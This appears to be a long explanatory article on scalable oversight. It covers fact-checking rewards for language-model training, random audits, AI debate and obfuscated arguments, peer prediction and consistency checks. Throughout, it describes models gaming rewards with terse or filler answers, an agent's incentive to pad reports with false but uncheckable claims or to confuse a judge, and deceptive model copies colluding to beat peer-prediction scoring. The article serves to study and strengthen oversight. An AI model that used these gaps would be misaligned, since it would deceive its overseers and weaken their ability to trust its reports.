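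The model can exploit this reward too by giving very short, uninformative answers. It learned to do this when the researchers weakened the term that keeps it near its original behavior. They also tried rewarding the share of claims that the documents did not contradict. The model then wrote correct but less relevant statements, and its AlpacaEval score fell.

*Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses a much stricter rule. The factual part of its reward is 1 only if the reference documents support every claim in the answer. After training, the share of correct claims in Qwen3-4B's biographies rose from 28.7% to 75.7%, while the number of claims fell from 16.6 to 8.0. The model also refused to answer about 30% of the biography questions.

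Yudong Wang and colleagues tried to stop the answers from shrinking. They rewarded answers that a judge found more informative than the original model's, but this did not help, perhaps because the judge kept choosing shorter, more accurate ones. Rewarding the number of claims did make answers longer, but it gave the lowest accuracy of the methods they compared.

To build the reward in *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) sample eight answers to each question from the original model, check the claims against Wikipedia, and discard those labeled "not enough info". The supported claims form a checklist of facts that the model evidently knows. The supported and refuted claims together train a small reward model to estimate whether a claim is true.

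During the main training, the model is rewarded for covering the checklist accurately and for making claims that the reward model rates as likely to be true. No search takes place at this stage, so even a claim that nobody could check gets a score. This avoids automatically penalizing claims for lack of evidence, but the reward model must extrapolate the score from its training on claims that could be settled using Wikipedia.

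The checklist was essential. With both parts, Qwen2.5-14B's factual precision on biographies rose from 46.8% to 61.2%, and a judge preferred its answers over the original model's in 94.6% of comparisons on LongFact, a set of questions requiring long factual answers. Without the checklist, precision rose to 69.6%, but the judge preferred the trained model's LongFact answers only 36.8% of the time, and its recall (how many relevant facts it covered) on LongWiki, another question set, fell from 0.66 to 0.37.

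The factual parts of the search-based rewards would treat the battery report very differently, if the maintenance logs served as the documents.

| Reward | As written | Seven open claims deleted | False claim reworded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supported claims / (all claims + 1) | 0.57 | 0.86 | 0.57 |
| 1 if every claim has support | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 if no claim is contradicted | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Share of claims not contradicted | 0.95 | 0.92 | 1.00 |

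The last rule counts each open claim as a success, so deleting open claims lowers the score. An agent could dilute any number of errors by adding statements that nobody can refute.

### Do the gains hold up?

Other researchers have had trouble repeating these improvements. Luo and colleagues trained several models with the VeriScore reward and the binary reward, as comparisons for their own method. Both rewards raised Llama 3.1 8B from 61.5 to about 68 on a score that combines accuracy with detail. But Qwen3-8B went from 65.6 to 65.2 with one reward and 65.8 with the other, and the smaller Qwen3-4B got slightly worse with both.

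In October 2026, Amatya, Setty and colleagues published a much broader test, *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* They tried to reproduce five methods: FLAME, FactAlign, KnowRL, FAITH and Xilun Chen's VeriScore-based method, which they call FactGRPO. They did not test the binary reward or knowledge-level consistency training. They first repeated each method in a setup close to the original, then applied all five to Llama 3.1 8B and compared the results on the same questions. They could not fully reproduce any of the published results.

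The KnowRL result shows that a published gain can be reproducible and still mean little. As reported, the released model was more accurate than its starting model on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, scoring 5.7% against 2.0% in the new test. But this measure counts only the questions a model answers. The trained model declined 93% of the 500 questions and answered two correctly, while the starting model declined 10% and answered nine correctly.

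FLAME still improved factual accuracy, but by 2.6 points on biographies instead of the published 5.6. The claim that it did so without becoming less helpful did not hold up, since a judge preferred its answers to the standard version's only 37.7% of the time, compared with the published 51.2%.

On the common questions, no method improved substantially on the untrained model. The table shows the results for biographies. The last column counts only supported claims that an AI judge considered relevant to the question.

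| Method | Claims per answer | Supported | Supported and relevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 27.6 | 35.1% | 28.3% |
| FLAME | 23.5 | 33.8% | 29.4% |
| FactAlign | 27.1 | 34.3% | 28.4% |
| KnowRL | 29.8 | 28.1% | 23.7% |
| FactGRPO | 25.4 | 34.2% | 30.1% |
| FAITH | 0.6 | 37.4% | 37.2% |

FAITH has the highest accuracy because it writes very little. Its training was designed around short questions with known answers, and the average biography shrank from 274 words to 3.

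Amatya and colleagues concluded that the rewards favor length, format or brevity instead of factual accuracy. They tested this by scoring every model's answers with every method's reward. Only two of the five rewards gave their own model's answers higher scores than the untrained model's. FactGRPO's reward was one of the two, but only because all the other models' answers failed its formatting check. FLAME's reward gave the untrained model's answers higher scores than FLAME's own.

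They also counted *filler claims*, claims that the evidence supports but that do not address the question. For every method that wrote at length, about two-fifths of the long answers contained at least one. In one FactGRPO run, a model asked for a biography of the garden designer Diego Suarez replied that it had no information about him, then explained that garden designers consider climate and soil, and named some famous designers. The answer scored 0.93 on the factual part of the reward. The judge's preference contributes at most 0.1, so it could do little to offset that score.

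But training may not have caused most of the filler. The relevance check removed an average of 1.4 supported claims from each of the untrained model's biographies and 1.1 from each of FactGRPO's. On a second set of questions, it removed 4.0 for the untrained model and 4.4 for FactGRPO. These figures are upper limits, because the two people who checked a sample of the labels agreed with only 55% of the "irrelevant" ones. The evidence better supports the conclusion that the reward favors filler, since scores rose with the number of filler claims, and that this brief training did not get rid of it.

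The check on the labels also matters for any rule that counts claims without evidence as false. Where the two people agreed with each other, they confirmed 97% of the claims VeriScore accepted but only 65% of its rejections. For about a third of the rejected claims, the search results contained support that the program had missed. Changing the source mattered even more. When the researchers checked the biographies against Wikipedia, they found support for only about two-fifths of the claims that the web had supported.

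This is good evidence that published gains in this field depend heavily on how people measure them, but weaker evidence that the rewards cannot work. Amatya and colleagues compared the methods on one 8-billion-parameter model, training it once with each method and adjusting only a small set of added weights. They gave FactGRPO about a tenth of its published training steps, and its reward had barely risen by the end. As they acknowledge, Xilun Chen and colleagues could still be right about what the full training achieves.

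### Random audits

Two of the battery report's open claims remain unverified only because nobody has paid a laboratory to test them. An overseer who can't afford to test every such claim could test a few at random and heavily penalize any that prove false.

Suppose a false claim gains the agent *g* if nobody detects it and costs *L* if somebody does, while leaving the claim out earns nothing. If the overseer audits a share *a* of such claims and the laboratory always finds the truth, a false claim earns on average

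(1 − *a*)*g* − *aL*.

This is negative when *a* is greater than *g*/(*g* + *L*). With *g* = 1 and *L* = 9, the overseer has to audit more than 10% of the claims, which costs an average of just over $500 per claim if each test costs $5,000. The scheme's big advantage over a fixed penalty is that it doesn't penalize true claims.

An audit rate just above 10% deters only claims that the agent knows to be false. If the agent thinks a claim has probability *p* of being true, asserting it earns on average *g* − (1 − *p*)*a*(*g* + *L*). With the same *g* and *L*, if the overseer audits 20% of claims, the agent gains by asserting only those it is more than 50% sure of. Auditing 40% raises that threshold to 75%. The agent is 56% confident in the lithium claim, so it would include the claim at the 20% audit rate and omit it at 40%. An overseer can therefore use the audit rate to set a confidence threshold.

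Laboratories also make mistakes. If the test misses half of all false claims, the minimum audit rate doubles to 20%.

In theory, a larger penalty allows fewer audits. With *L* at 99, any audit rate above 1% is enough. But an agent in training learns from the penalties it actually receives. If it makes 50 false laboratory claims between one update and the next, a 1% audit rate will miss all of them about 61% of the time, and those updates will reinforce the false claims. The overseer also has to choose which claims to audit at random, after the agent has written them. If the agent could predict which claims the laboratory would test, it would need to be careful only with those.

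Audits don't deter false claims that nobody can check. Auditing the claim about last winter's charging would produce no evidence either way, so a false version earns *g* regardless of the audit rate or penalty. Auditing other claims can make the problem worse, because once a false statement about the electrolyte loses points on average, an agent that wants to fill out its diagnosis does better with a false statement about what would have happened last winter. The overseer can remove that advantage only by no longer rewarding uncheckable claims or by deducting a fixed penalty for them, and both options treat true claims of this kind the same as false ones.

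## Using a second model to turn claims into checkable ones

An overseer could use a second AI model to make some unverifiable claims checkable before applying discounts, penalties or audits to the rest. The engineer can't follow the agent's 90-page derivation, but could probably check a single page if another model pointed out which page was wrong.

### How debate narrows a dispute

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed training models to debate each other before a human judge. Two models see the same question and each gives an answer. They take turns making short statements, and the judge then picks the model that gave the most true and useful information. Only one model can win, so each has a reason to expose the other's errors. The results of the debates supply the training reward. After training, people can take a model's answer without holding a debate.

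"AI Safety via Debate" gives the example of someone asking where to go on vacation. One model answers Alaska and the other Bali, which sounds warmer. The first replies that the traveler's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second says that expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge now has to check only how long a passport takes, instead of comparing the two places in every respect.

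Their arithmetic example shows the narrowing more exactly. Suppose a model states how many prime numbers there are below a million, and the judge can't repeat the count. The model must also state how many there are below 500,000. If the total is wrong, the count for at least one half is also wrong, and the opponent picks that half. The model splits it again, and after about 20 rounds they disagree only about whether a single number is prime, which the judge can check. The same halving would reduce the 90-page derivation to one page in seven rounds, if the agent could state the intermediate result at each split.

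Using a second model to challenge the first depends on a claim by Irving and colleagues that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." They treated this as a question for experiments. They showed that, in theory, a judge with limited computing power and two ideal debaters could settle any problem in PSPACE, a class that includes perfect play in games of limited length, while a judge who checks answers directly can settle only problems whose solutions are easy to check. They called these results analogies, since real models don't have unlimited computing power. In their one small experiment, two programs argued about a handwritten digit by revealing pixels, which raised the accuracy of a classifier that saw only six pixels from 59.4% to 88.9%.

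They also noted a limit. Two models can't usefully debate whether a coin landed heads if nobody ever reveals the coin.

### When a critic helps a weaker judge

Later experiments with language models gave mixed results. In Khan and colleagues' debates, the judge couldn't see the text in question, so the debaters helped partly by quoting it. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested whether debate still helps when the judge can see the whole problem and the proposed answer.

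The experiments used programming problems and ARC-AGI-2, a set of logic puzzles about colored grids. A strong model proposed an answer and argued for it. A second copy of that model, the critic, decided whether it agreed and gave its reasons. Neither the proposer nor the critic had to defend a position it had not chosen. A weaker model then judged whether the answer was correct. In the comparison case, called *consultancy*, the proposer argued for its answer without a critic.

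The researchers scored the judges by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognizing correct answers and recognizing incorrect ones. If 70% of the answers are correct, a judge that approves everything is 70% accurate but has a macro-F1 of 41%. The last two columns of the table show the share of correct verdicts in which the judge did its own checking.

| Debater and judge | Task | Gain from debate (points) | Judge checked, consultancy | Judge checked, debate |
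|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling correct answers from incorrect ones, and when the judge checked the criticism instead of taking it on trust. Both conditions held for the top three pairs and failed for the bottom two, where the critic had almost no advantage over the judge. In all five pairs, the critic was better at checking answers than at producing them, so that alone was not enough.

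*When does debate help a weak judge?*, a post about the same experiments, gives an example of a useful criticism. The task was to build a tree (a branching structure with a root) that has *n* nodes and whose subtree sizes add up to *s*. A node's subtree is the node itself plus everything below it. The total is smallest when all the other nodes hang directly from the root. The root's subtree then has size *n* and each of the other *n* − 1 subtrees has size 1, so the total is 2*n* − 1. But the proposed program refused a request only when *s* was less than *n*.

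Without a critic, the judge retraced the sample inputs and one trivial case, and accepted the program. The critic pointed to the star-shaped tree and gave a failing input. The judge then recalculated the minimum total and traced the program with *n* = 3 and *s* = 3. The program accepted the request even though no tree with three nodes has a total below 5, so the judge changed its verdict. The judge could make this check without knowing how to write a correct program.

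In one of the gpt-oss debates, the critic correctly reported that a program failed when *n* was zero, but the judge rejected the criticism with high confidence. The judge had drawn up a table of checks in which the program handled zero as a special case, though the code contained no such case.

On the three pairs where debate helped, judges accepted wrong answers 7 to 10 percentage points less often. Accepting a wrong answer is the more harmful mistake in training because it rewards bad work. Nearly all the benefit came from the critic's first message. When the researchers removed the later rebuttals, these judges gave the same verdict 94–99% of the time. An overseer who only wants to decide whether to rely on an answer can therefore save money by asking for one independent critique.

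The sizes of the gains are less certain than they appear in the table. With a simpler prompt, the Qwen3.5-122B gain fell from 14.0 points to 7.3 because the judge did better under consultancy. The three successful pairs were also the most capable, so with only five pairs, the effect of the two conditions can't be separated from that of general ability. An overseer can test for both conditions in advance by comparing the critic and judge on a sample with known answers and reading the judge's output to see whether it does any checking.

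Elasky and colleagues measured verdicts but not how training on them affects a model. Google DeepMind's *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* provides some evidence on that. The researchers trained models on mathematics problems, using an AI judge's verdicts as the reward. When they trained a single model this way, the judge's reward kept rising while true accuracy soon peaked and then fell. With debate, both rose. The researchers could tell these outcomes apart only because they had the correct answers.

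### Flaws that nobody can locate

A debate can narrow down a false claim only if the opponent can find the flaw. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported on debates about physics questions with human debaters and judges. A dishonest debater could often build an argument with an error that both sides knew was there but neither could find. They called this an *obfuscated argument*.

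The simplest example uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two primes. A standard test shows that the number has factors other than 1 and itself, but doesn't find them. A dishonest debater can still argue that there are no such factors below some number X and none above it. The opponent knows that at least one of these claims is false but can't tell which without factoring the number. Splitting each range again doesn't help the opponent.

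Barnes and Christiano also gave a general method for defending a false answer. The debater picks a related subclaim that is about 50% likely to be true, then argues that the subclaim holds and that it implies the answer. The debater defends each step the same way. In their formal version, two rounds of this produce four steps, exactly one of which is false, and further rounds make the chance that any particular step is false as small as the debater likes.

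Honest arguments can look the same to the judge. They may also be long and depend on every step, and an honest debater can't prove that a long argument contains no error. Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps, and the judge thinks it equally likely to be sound or to contain one fatal flaw. If there is a flaw, checking 20 random steps finds it 2% of the time. If all 20 pass, the judge's confidence that the argument is sound rises from 50% to 50.5%.

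Random checks work much better when the conclusion can survive a few mistakes. If the conclusion fails only when at least 100 of the 1,000 steps are wrong, 20 random checks would expose a false conclusion about 88% of the time. Barnes and Christiano concluded that debate can be trusted only for arguments that are small enough to search or robust in this way, and that many important decisions have neither kind of argument to support them.

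### Putting probabilities on subclaims

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) changed the rules so that the opponent no longer has to find the flaw. One model, the *prover*, breaks its claim into subclaims, and another, the *estimator*, gives a probability for each. The prover then chooses one subclaim, bets that its probability is too low or too high, and breaks that subclaim down in turn. The process repeats, with a new bet each round, until a human can judge what is left. The 2026 paper corrects an error in the main theorem of the first version, released in 2025.

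To see why this helps, suppose both models know that exactly one of the derivation's 90 pages is wrong but can't tell which. The estimator gives each page an 89/90 chance of being right and gives the whole derivation no chance. If the prover bets that some page deserves a higher probability, it gains 1/90 when the page is right and loses 89/90 when it is wrong. Its average gain is

(89/90) × (1/90) − (1/90) × (89/90) = 0.

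The prover can't profit from a flaw that it can't locate either, and the estimator wins without finding it.

The weakness appears when all 90 pages are right and a dishonest estimator insists that one is wrong. An honest prover can bet on any page and win, but it gains only 1/90, so the estimator loses very little by rejecting a sound argument. The guarantee therefore requires the argument to be *stable*. An argument has stability ρ if the conclusion's chance of being wrong is at most ρε whenever each subclaim's chance of being wrong is at most ε. A smaller ρ is better. If a single bad page ruins the derivation, ρ is 90. Brown-Cohen and colleagues contrast this with a case where two-thirds of studies support a drug and the claim is that most do. A quarter of the supporting studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so ρ is only 4.

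The guarantee also needs several other assumptions:

- An honest prover can find at least one stable breakdown and can answer every subclaim in it correctly.
- Each step has only a few subclaims, because the bound on the estimator's work grows about eightfold with each one added. (The 90-page example ignores this to keep the arithmetic short.)
- The human judgments at the end are right.
- Training reaches an equilibrium in which the estimator responds about as well as possible to the prover.

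Even then, the guarantee applies to the average over many questions, not to each verdict. If stability fails, an honest estimator can still defeat false arguments, but true ones may lose as well. The battery derivation is the kind of argument that could lose even if correct. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that future protocols might require machine-checked proofs for mathematical subclaims and keep this form of debate for claims that rest on much imprecise evidence.

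In 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute set out what a developer would have to show before relying on a debate-trained system. The list includes stability, good human judgments, and evidence that the models did not hold back during training, because a model that never tries a counterargument can't learn to use it. The institute did not yet know how to get this evidence reliably. Practical results are also discouraging so far. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou trained language models with the prover-estimator rules and carefully matched the rewards to the theory, but still found misaligned incentives.

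### What an undecided debate should earn

Anthropic's *Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* proposed another response to obfuscated arguments, which is to let a debate end undecided if neither side makes a complete and convincing case. The judge then never has to choose between two arguments it can't assess. For a similar reason, judges in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) gave probabilities, so they could report low confidence after a confusing debate.

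This works well for someone deciding what to believe, because an undecided debate leaves the engineer's estimate roughly where it was. A developer who trains on the debates also has to choose a reward for them. In Anthropic's experiments with versions of Claude 2, each debater's reward was the difference between the judge's scores for the two answers, so when the judge scored the answers about equally, both debaters received about zero. Training the debaters and the judge together raised the judge's accuracy from 73.1% to 77.7%, but every question in those experiments had a known answer.

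Zero sounds neutral, but it gives the losing side a reason to confuse the judge. Suppose a model defending a claim earns 1 if a clear debate vindicates it, −1 if a clear debate refutes it, and *u* if the debate ends undecided. The critic earns the opposite each time. If both think the claim has probability *p* of being true, the defender expects 2*p* − 1 from a clear debate. It therefore does better to confuse the judge when

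*p* < (1 + *u*)/2.

The critic expects 1 − 2*p* from a clear debate and −*u* from an undecided one, so it does better to confuse the judge when *p* is above the same threshold. When *u* is zero, confusion benefits the defender if the claim is probably false and the critic if it is probably true. Lowering *u* to −0.5 leaves the defender with that incentive only when the claim is less than 25% likely to be true, but the critic then has it whenever the likelihood is above 25%. No value of *u* removes the incentive from both models as long as one's gain is the other's loss.

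The developer could instead penalize both models whenever a debate ends undecided. Neither would then gain from confusing the judge, but a model that could avoid the penalty by staying silent would end up following the checkability rule. The prover-estimator rules penalize only the prover, which has the same drawback.

A reasonable compromise is to set *u* according to how often undecided claims later prove true. If laboratory tests later confirm 70% of the diagnoses that debates left undecided, *u* should be 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, the average such a claim would have earned in a clear debate. Defenders of worse-than-average claims would still gain from confusion, so the developer would have to keep testing claims and adjusting *u*. This method doesn't work for claims that nobody can ever test.

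### Questioning one model

Most people who use AI have only one model's answer and no second model to challenge it. An interactive proof is a procedure in which a weak checker questions a single powerful source. Zhang and colleagues' protocol, published in September 2026, adapts this idea for a human checker who may make mistakes. Their main example is a conference schedule that supposedly has no conflicts. The organizer draws one requirement at random, so the model can't influence the choice, however persuasive it is. If the requirement is that a speaker's keynote and panel don't overlap, the organizer compares those entries with the original records.

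Let *d* be the chance that a correctly performed check exposes a false claim, and *c* the chance that the person performs the check correctly. Each passed check multiplies the evidence by 1/(1 − *cd*). The person accepts the claim only when the evidence reaches 20, which keeps the chance of accepting a false claim at 5% or below. The table shows what this requires if the model always supplies what the person asks for.

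| Chance that a check exposes a false claim | Chance that the person checks correctly | Checks needed | Guaranteed chance of accepting a true claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 100% | 5 | 100% |
| 1/2 | 99% | 5 | 95% |
| 1/2 | 90% | 6 | 53% |
| 1/20 | 100% | 59 | 100% |
| 1/20 | 99% | 60 | 55% |

Small human errors add up quickly, because a single failed check leads to rejection. The fourth row shows when the method is pointless. If a schedule has 20 requirements and might violate only one, random draws take 59 checks, while going through the list takes 20. Random questioning saves work only if a false claim would fail a large share of the checks, so it has the same difficulty as debate with a single hidden flaw. The protocol also covers only statements that are definitely true or false.

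Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, use the fact that an AI model's state, unlike a human witness's, can be saved and restored. The overseer saves the state, asks a question, restores the state and asks a different question. The model can't fit its second answer to the first, unless it can store notes somewhere that the overseer doesn't restore. They point out that their method, unlike standard debate, does not assume that one of two models argues for the correct answer. In a test, the checker had to repeat only about 76 of the roughly 67 million small image judgments combined in a calculation. The method again requires that the final answer would still hold if a small share of the inputs were wrong.

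### True statements that mislead

A judge can come away with false beliefs even if every statement the judge checks is true. In Barnes and Christiano's debates, a dishonest debater could make a series of correct claims that together suggested a wrong answer. The opponent had to pick one claim to attack and found nothing wrong with any of them. Barnes and Christiano then added a question to each round, asking which answer was better given everything said so far, so that the opponent could attack the implication directly.

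This helps only when the misleading implication concerns the question under debate. In *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) studied how a debate can affect the judge's other beliefs. A debater can usually win with many different sets of true statements, so it can choose one that also serves another aim. For example, in a debate about the water in one supplier's electrolyte, an agent could argue for the right verdict using only accurate facts, all chosen to make a rival supplier look dependable. The engineer would then be right about the electrolyte but might still sign a bad contract. Holland and colleagues showed in a mathematical model that such influence can be tiny in each round and still add up over a long debate. They proposed checking for slants that persist across rounds, which limits the problem but doesn't remove it.

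### Which claims come within reach

Five obstacles kept the engineer from checking the seven open claims in the battery report. A second model can help with each, but arguments can help with only one, a lack of understanding.

| Obstacle | What a second model can do | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | Find an existing record, or the cheapest decisive test | Somebody still has to measure |
| Difficulty | Point to the faulty page | Flaws that neither model can locate |
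| Outcome in the future | Expose errors in the data or reasoning | The outcome |
| Counterfactual | Challenge the assumptions about how cells respond to slow charging | What would have happened last winter |
| Only the agent had access | Look for traces that the session left | The session itself, if it left none |

Most of the experimental support for debate also comes from the second row. Elasky and colleagues chose tasks in which the judge had all the information and lacked only the skill to use it. The unlogged session is at the other extreme, like a coin that nobody reveals. Two models could argue about it indefinitely without giving the engineer anything to check.

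A second model could be worth using for the two laboratory claims, even though it can't physically examine the cells. If it predicted that lithium deposits should be heaviest in the cells that charged fastest in the cold, the engineer could send the laboratory two cells instead of twenty. It might also find that the supplier's certificates already list the water content.

Debate may also be a poor way to check the diagnosis and the forecasts. Barnes and Christiano expected it to work mainly for knowledge that comes from step-by-step reasoning, rather than from patterns in many examples. An agent that has learned from thousands of failed batteries might recognize lithium damage reliably but be unable to give an argument that an engineer could follow. A critic could fairly object that the diagnosis lacks support, and a judge who went by the arguments would reject it. For claims of this kind,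 the agent's record on past diagnoses may be better evidence than anything it could say in a debate.

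## Scoring answers without knowing the truth

An overseer cannot use a laboratory test, a log or a debate to settle whether slower charging would have saved the battery cells last winter. Some economists and computer scientists argue that the overseer can still score such claims by comparing them with other answers. These can come from different sources or from the same model's responses to related questions.

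### Peer prediction

Peer prediction rewards an answer for helping to predict somebody else's answer. Suppose the company separately asks two AI agents whether slower charging would have saved the cells. A third model, the predictor, estimates the probability of the second agent's answer twice, before and after reading the first agent's answer. The first agent earns

log Pr(second answer | first answer) − log Pr(second answer).

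If reading the first answer raises the predictor's probability from 0.2 to 0.5, the first agent earns ln(0.5/0.2) = ln 2.5 ≈ 0.92. An answer that leaves the probability unchanged earns nothing, and one that lowers it loses points.

To see why honesty can score higher, suppose the company asks many yes-or-no questions of this kind. Each agent concludes "yes" half the time, and the two reach the same conclusion 80% of the time because they respond to the same evidence. If the predictor uses these figures, a match scores ln(0.8/0.5) = 0.47 and a mismatch scores −0.92. The table shows the first agent's average score when the second agent is honest.

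| First agent's policy | Average score |
|---|---|
| Report its real conclusion | 0.19 |
| Always answer "yes", or toss a coin | −0.22 |
| Report the opposite of its conclusion | −0.64 |

Honest reporting scores better, even though nobody learns what slower charging would have done. But if both agents reported the opposite of their conclusions, and the predictor expected this, they would match just as often and earn the same 0.19.

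A related method, the Bayesian truth serum, which Drazen Prelec proposed in 2004, asks people for their own answer and for a prediction of how others will answer. It gives higher scores to answers that turn out to be more common than people predicted. Lehmann (2025), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, reviewed more than 25 methods of this kind and found the evidence too weak to recommend using them yet. Most tests of the truth serum simply told people that honesty would maximize their reward, without explaining the scoring. People did answer more accurately, but this supports the use of that reassurance rather than the scoring formula. This objection is weaker for AI, since a training algorithm acts on the scores whether or not the model understands them.

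### Repairing a deceptive model

In *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026) used peer prediction to train a language model. They first corrupted Llama 3.1 8B by training it on 50,000 deceptive answers. To reverse this, they collected answers from four copies of Llama, one of which was told to deceive, and scored each answer by how well it helped a predictor anticipate the others. They then trained the corrupted model on 120,000 pairs of answers to prefer the higher-scoring one. The questions covered 85 subjects, and the researchers used the correct answers only to measure the result.

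The predictor had 0.135 billion parameters, about a sixtieth as many as the model under repair, but the training still recovered most of the lost accuracy. It also worked better than training on the verdicts of an AI judge with 7 billion parameters. The same training had little effect on an uncorrupted model, so the experiment shows that peer prediction can repair a damaged model but not that it can improve a normal one.

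Qiu and colleagues also tested whether the scores could distinguish honest models from deceptive ones. AI judges did worse than random guessing when the deceptive models were 5 to 20 times their size. Peer prediction did better as the size gap grew, and it still worked when the models were more than 100 times the predictor's size. The researchers explain that a weak predictor can't solve the problem itself, so it depends heavily on the answer it is given, which makes an honest answer more helpful and a deceptive one more harmful.

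This result is striking because the judge is usually the weak point in scalable oversight. But detecting deception is different from detecting mistakes, and the paper's appendix is less encouraging about the latter. The table shows how strongly the scores correlated with whether individual answers were correct for models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters.

| Size of predictor or judge | Peer prediction | AI judge |
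|---|---|---|
| 0.135 billion | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 0.5 billion | 0.19 | −0.02 |
| 3 billion | −0.04 | 0.19 |
| 7 billion | −0.16 | 0.24 |

With the largest predictor, correct answers tended to score lower than incorrect ones. All the correlations are small, partly because each answer is either right or wrong while the scores vary continuously, but this doesn't explain the change of sign. An overseer therefore has to choose the predictor carefully. Qiu and colleagues suggest trying several on a small set of tasks with known answers, so the method still needs some access to the truth.

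Peer prediction's performance also varied by subject. The correlation between average score and average accuracy was 0.80 in mathematics and 0.75 in physics, but 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. The method seems to work best in subjects where an overseer has other ways to check answers.

### What the guarantee assumes

Qiu and colleagues give a mathematical guarantee, based on earlier work. If all the other models and predictors are honest, no model can raise its expected score by being dishonest. No other equilibrium pays any model more. The guarantee depends on several assumptions:

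- All the models and predictors share the same prior, meaning that they start with the same probabilities for every combination of answers.
- Each model has one private answer to the question, which the others can't see.
- Models don't collude.

The shared prior is the least realistic of these, and the researchers call it the biggest barrier to practical use. Models trained on different data will have different expectations about what others will answer. A second theorem allows such differences if the priors all come from the same population, don't differ too much, and belong to a large enough group. The theorem asks for at least

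(16*K*/*ε*) × ln(*K*/*ε* + *A*/*δ*)

models and as many predictors. Here *K* limits how much the probabilities can vary, *ε* is the most that a model could gain by dishonesty, *A* is the number of possible answers, and *δ* is the chance that the guarantee fails. With *K* at 2, *ε* at 0.1, four possible answers and *δ* at 5%, this comes to about 1,470 of each. Free text allows vastly more possible answers and raises the requirement further. Smaller groups may work in practice, as the training experiment with four models and one predictor suggests, but the theorem doesn't cover them.

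Collusion is a problem in practice as well as in theory. In one test with four copies of Llama and a 7-billion-parameter predictor, deceptive copies scored higher than honest ones when they made up at least half the group. A much smaller predictor was less vulnerable to this, though its results were mixed when three of the four copies were deceptive.

*Sample Complexity of Peer Prediction* (2026) notes that few peer prediction methods provide good incentives without assuming something about how the sources' information is related. Even a perfect incentive would only make models report what they believe, which may be false.

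### Predicting another group's forecast

Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) divide forecasters into two groups and pay each person according to how close their forecast is to the other group's median. They designed this method, called reciprocal scoring, for questions with no timely answer, such as what a policy would have achieved or how many people pandemics will kill in the next century.

They illustrate the main danger with three forecasters, Anna, Bob and Charlie, who win a prize only if all three give the same number of pandemic deaths. They could all answer 0 without any effort, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. Each of these outcomes is stable, because nobody gains by changing their answer alone. The organizer can't tell which answer is the careful one, since the tournament is meant to find that out.

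Their solution is to include at least one person who always does the work. If Bob and Charlie know that this person is taking part, and expect careful work to lead everyone to the same answer, their best choice is to work hard too. Because the method then depends on the forecasters' reputations, Karger and colleagues recommend people with strong track records.

Reciprocal scoring can also discourage people from using information that only they have. Lehmann describes the same problem in a simpler game that pays two people for giving a picture the same label. Someone who recognizes an Iberian lynx is more likely to be paid for writing just "lynx", because the other player probably won't know the species. Karger and colleagues reply that in a large group somebody else will probably find the same information. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding it,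 the chance that they all miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. This argument doesn't apply to the battery agent's unlogged session, because no other forecaster could have seen it.

In their first study, 1,284 people forecast ten quantities that became known within a month, such as COVID-19 cases, temperatures and oil prices. The researchers told one group that the most accurate forecasters by Brier score would win $100. People in a second group could win the same prize if their forecasts came closest to those of a panel of superforecasters, and a third group received prizes at random. The table shows errors relative to the third group's average, in standard deviations, so lower numbers are better.

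| Group | People | Median error, middle forecast | Median error, full range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random prizes | 433 | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Brier score | 423 | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Reciprocal scoring | 428 | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Superforecasters | 17 | −0.87 | −0.82 |

Reciprocal scoring matched the Brier score on people's middle forecasts and did slightly worse on the full range. Both did better than random prizes. But as Lehmann points out, the participants were predicting a panel of proven experts rather than a group like themselves. These experts were superforecasters whose own prizes depended on the truth. The study therefore shows that people work hard to match trusted experts who have a reason to be accurate, but it doesn't test two groups that have only each other to predict.

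The second study did test that. In August 2020, two teams of about a dozen proven forecasters estimated how many lives each of 13 policies would save from COVID-19 in the United States. The teams worked separately but ranked the policies similarly, with a correlation of 0.83.

Nobody can check those rankings directly, but the teams also forecast total deaths, which can be checked. Their combined median for 2020 was 280,000, while the reported total was just under 379,000. For 2021 their median was about 110,000, but just under 317,000 people had died by late September. An error in the total doesn't necessarily make the ranking wrong, because it may affect the forecasts for all the policies similarly. But skilled, careful forecasters who were paid to match one another were still far too optimistic about the total.

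### Answers that cannot all be right

Consistency checks need only one model. If an agent gives a 50% chance that the replacement cells will keep 90% of their capacity and a 60% chance that they won't, at least one figure is wrong. The engineer can discover this today, without waiting a year for the outcome.

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, proposed checking models for consistency when they outperform their human judges. One of their examples was Leela Chess Zero, a program that plays chess far better than people. People can't say what its evaluation of a position should be, but they know that rotating a board without pawns doesn't change who is winning. In rare cases, rotating or mirroring the position changed the program's estimate of a player's winning chances by up to 69%.

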